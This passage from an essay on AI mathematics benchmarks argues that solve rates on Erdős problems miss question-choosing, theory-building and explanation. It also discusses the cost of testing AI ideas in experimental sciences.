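### Choosing questions

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that FrontierMath Erdős measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, and that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Even a model that solved all 68 conjectures would not have shown that it could come up with such questions itself.

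The mathematician Litt says he sees his research mainly as a search for the simplest cases that mathematicians don't yet understand, with problem-solving secondary. He also says that in his own work, discovering the statement of a crucial lemma (an intermediate result that helps prove a larger one) is often much harder than proving it. If Litt is right, a benchmark that gives the model a finished question may skip the hardest part of research.

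The best reply to Litt starts from his own example. A model attempting an open conjecture is given only the final statement, so it has to work out which lemmas would be true, useful and within its ability to prove. Astra did this without human help for each of the conjectures it solved. A hard enough assigned problem therefore tests the skill that Litt finds harder than proving, although it doesn't test the choice of the main question.

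There is also a little evidence that models can change the question when the original is too hard. Claude's new result in August was an unintended by-product of its attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American called the result AI's first major advance on the distribution of prime numbers. But a single published success doesn't show how often models find something useful when they depart from the original problem.

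The reply is weaker against the other half of Litt's view, because deciding which gap in our understanding is worth studying is different from solving a problem that has already been posed. Nicholas Williams similarly points out in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be.

Sauer warns his colleagues against defensively narrowing their work to whatever they currently regard as human qualities, which he thinks would force them into a diminishing role. That is sensible advice about the future, given how quickly AI has passed other limits, but a solve rate still doesn't measure taste. A direct test would be to have mathematicians and models propose conjectures in the same field, hide who proposed which, and count how many from each group lead to useful work over the next few years.

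### Building theories and explaining results

Building a theory means finding definitions and methods that make many problems easier, including ones nobody has posed yet. A benchmark score reflects this work only if it helps the model solve a problem on the list. A mathematician who spent five years on a new theory and solved none of the 68 conjectures would score zero, even if others later used the theory to solve ten of them.

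Explaining a result can also improve it. Astra's disproof of problem 1 builds its sets of numbers from a sequence of matrices, or grids of numbers. While trying to understand it, Bloom reworked the argument using lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found this more natural. Astra's version also doesn't show how large a set has to be before it beats a given fraction of 2ⁿ, but Adamczewski and Bloom think a little more work could probably show this.

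Ding compared the wording of AI accounts and human papers and found the widest gap in explaining methods, where the human papers scored 1.18 standard deviations higher. The AI accounts scored 0.86 standard deviations higher in connecting different fields, which fits Bloom's picture of AI filling gaps between specialities.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that a problem can be solved before the solution is explained. Volunteers could confirm within a day that the proof was correct, but the Lean and Mathlib communities were still looking forward to work explaining its new ideas. The problem would count as solved on a benchmark, even though most of the work remained for a mathematician who wants to use those ideas elsewhere.

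### Other mathematics and other sciences

Erdős's problems are an unusual sample of mathematics. Many are short questions about whole numbers, graphs or points in a plane that someone can state in Lean without first building a large theory. Bloom's selection also favours the subjects that he and Erdős liked. A model's score on this list could overstate its ability in a field where stating the question takes hundreds of pages of definitions, or understate it in a field where fewer people have looked for short arguments.

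The other results of 2026 make it unlikely that AI's ability is limited to Erdős problems. OpenAI's October release covers most broad areas of mathematics, including group theory and topology, and the two famous results came from number theory and four-dimensional geometry. But these results don't give a solve rate for any particular field, and the 3% on Bloom's list would be a poor estimate of one.

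The scores are weaker evidence about other sciences, mainly because checking answers there is often more expensive. Astra could test a proof in Lean for almost nothing, find the mistake and try again many times within a $300 budget. In much of biology or chemistry, testing an idea means running an experiment. If 3% of a system's ideas are right, researchers have to test about 33 of them to find one that works. At $10,000 per experiment, each success would cost about $330,000, not counting the cost of running the model.

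Theoretical physics and computer science are closer to mathematics, since many of their open questions also call for proofs or calculations. According to one of the AI judges, Astra did better in physics than in mathematics on OpenProblemBench, but none of its physics answers had to pass an experimental test.
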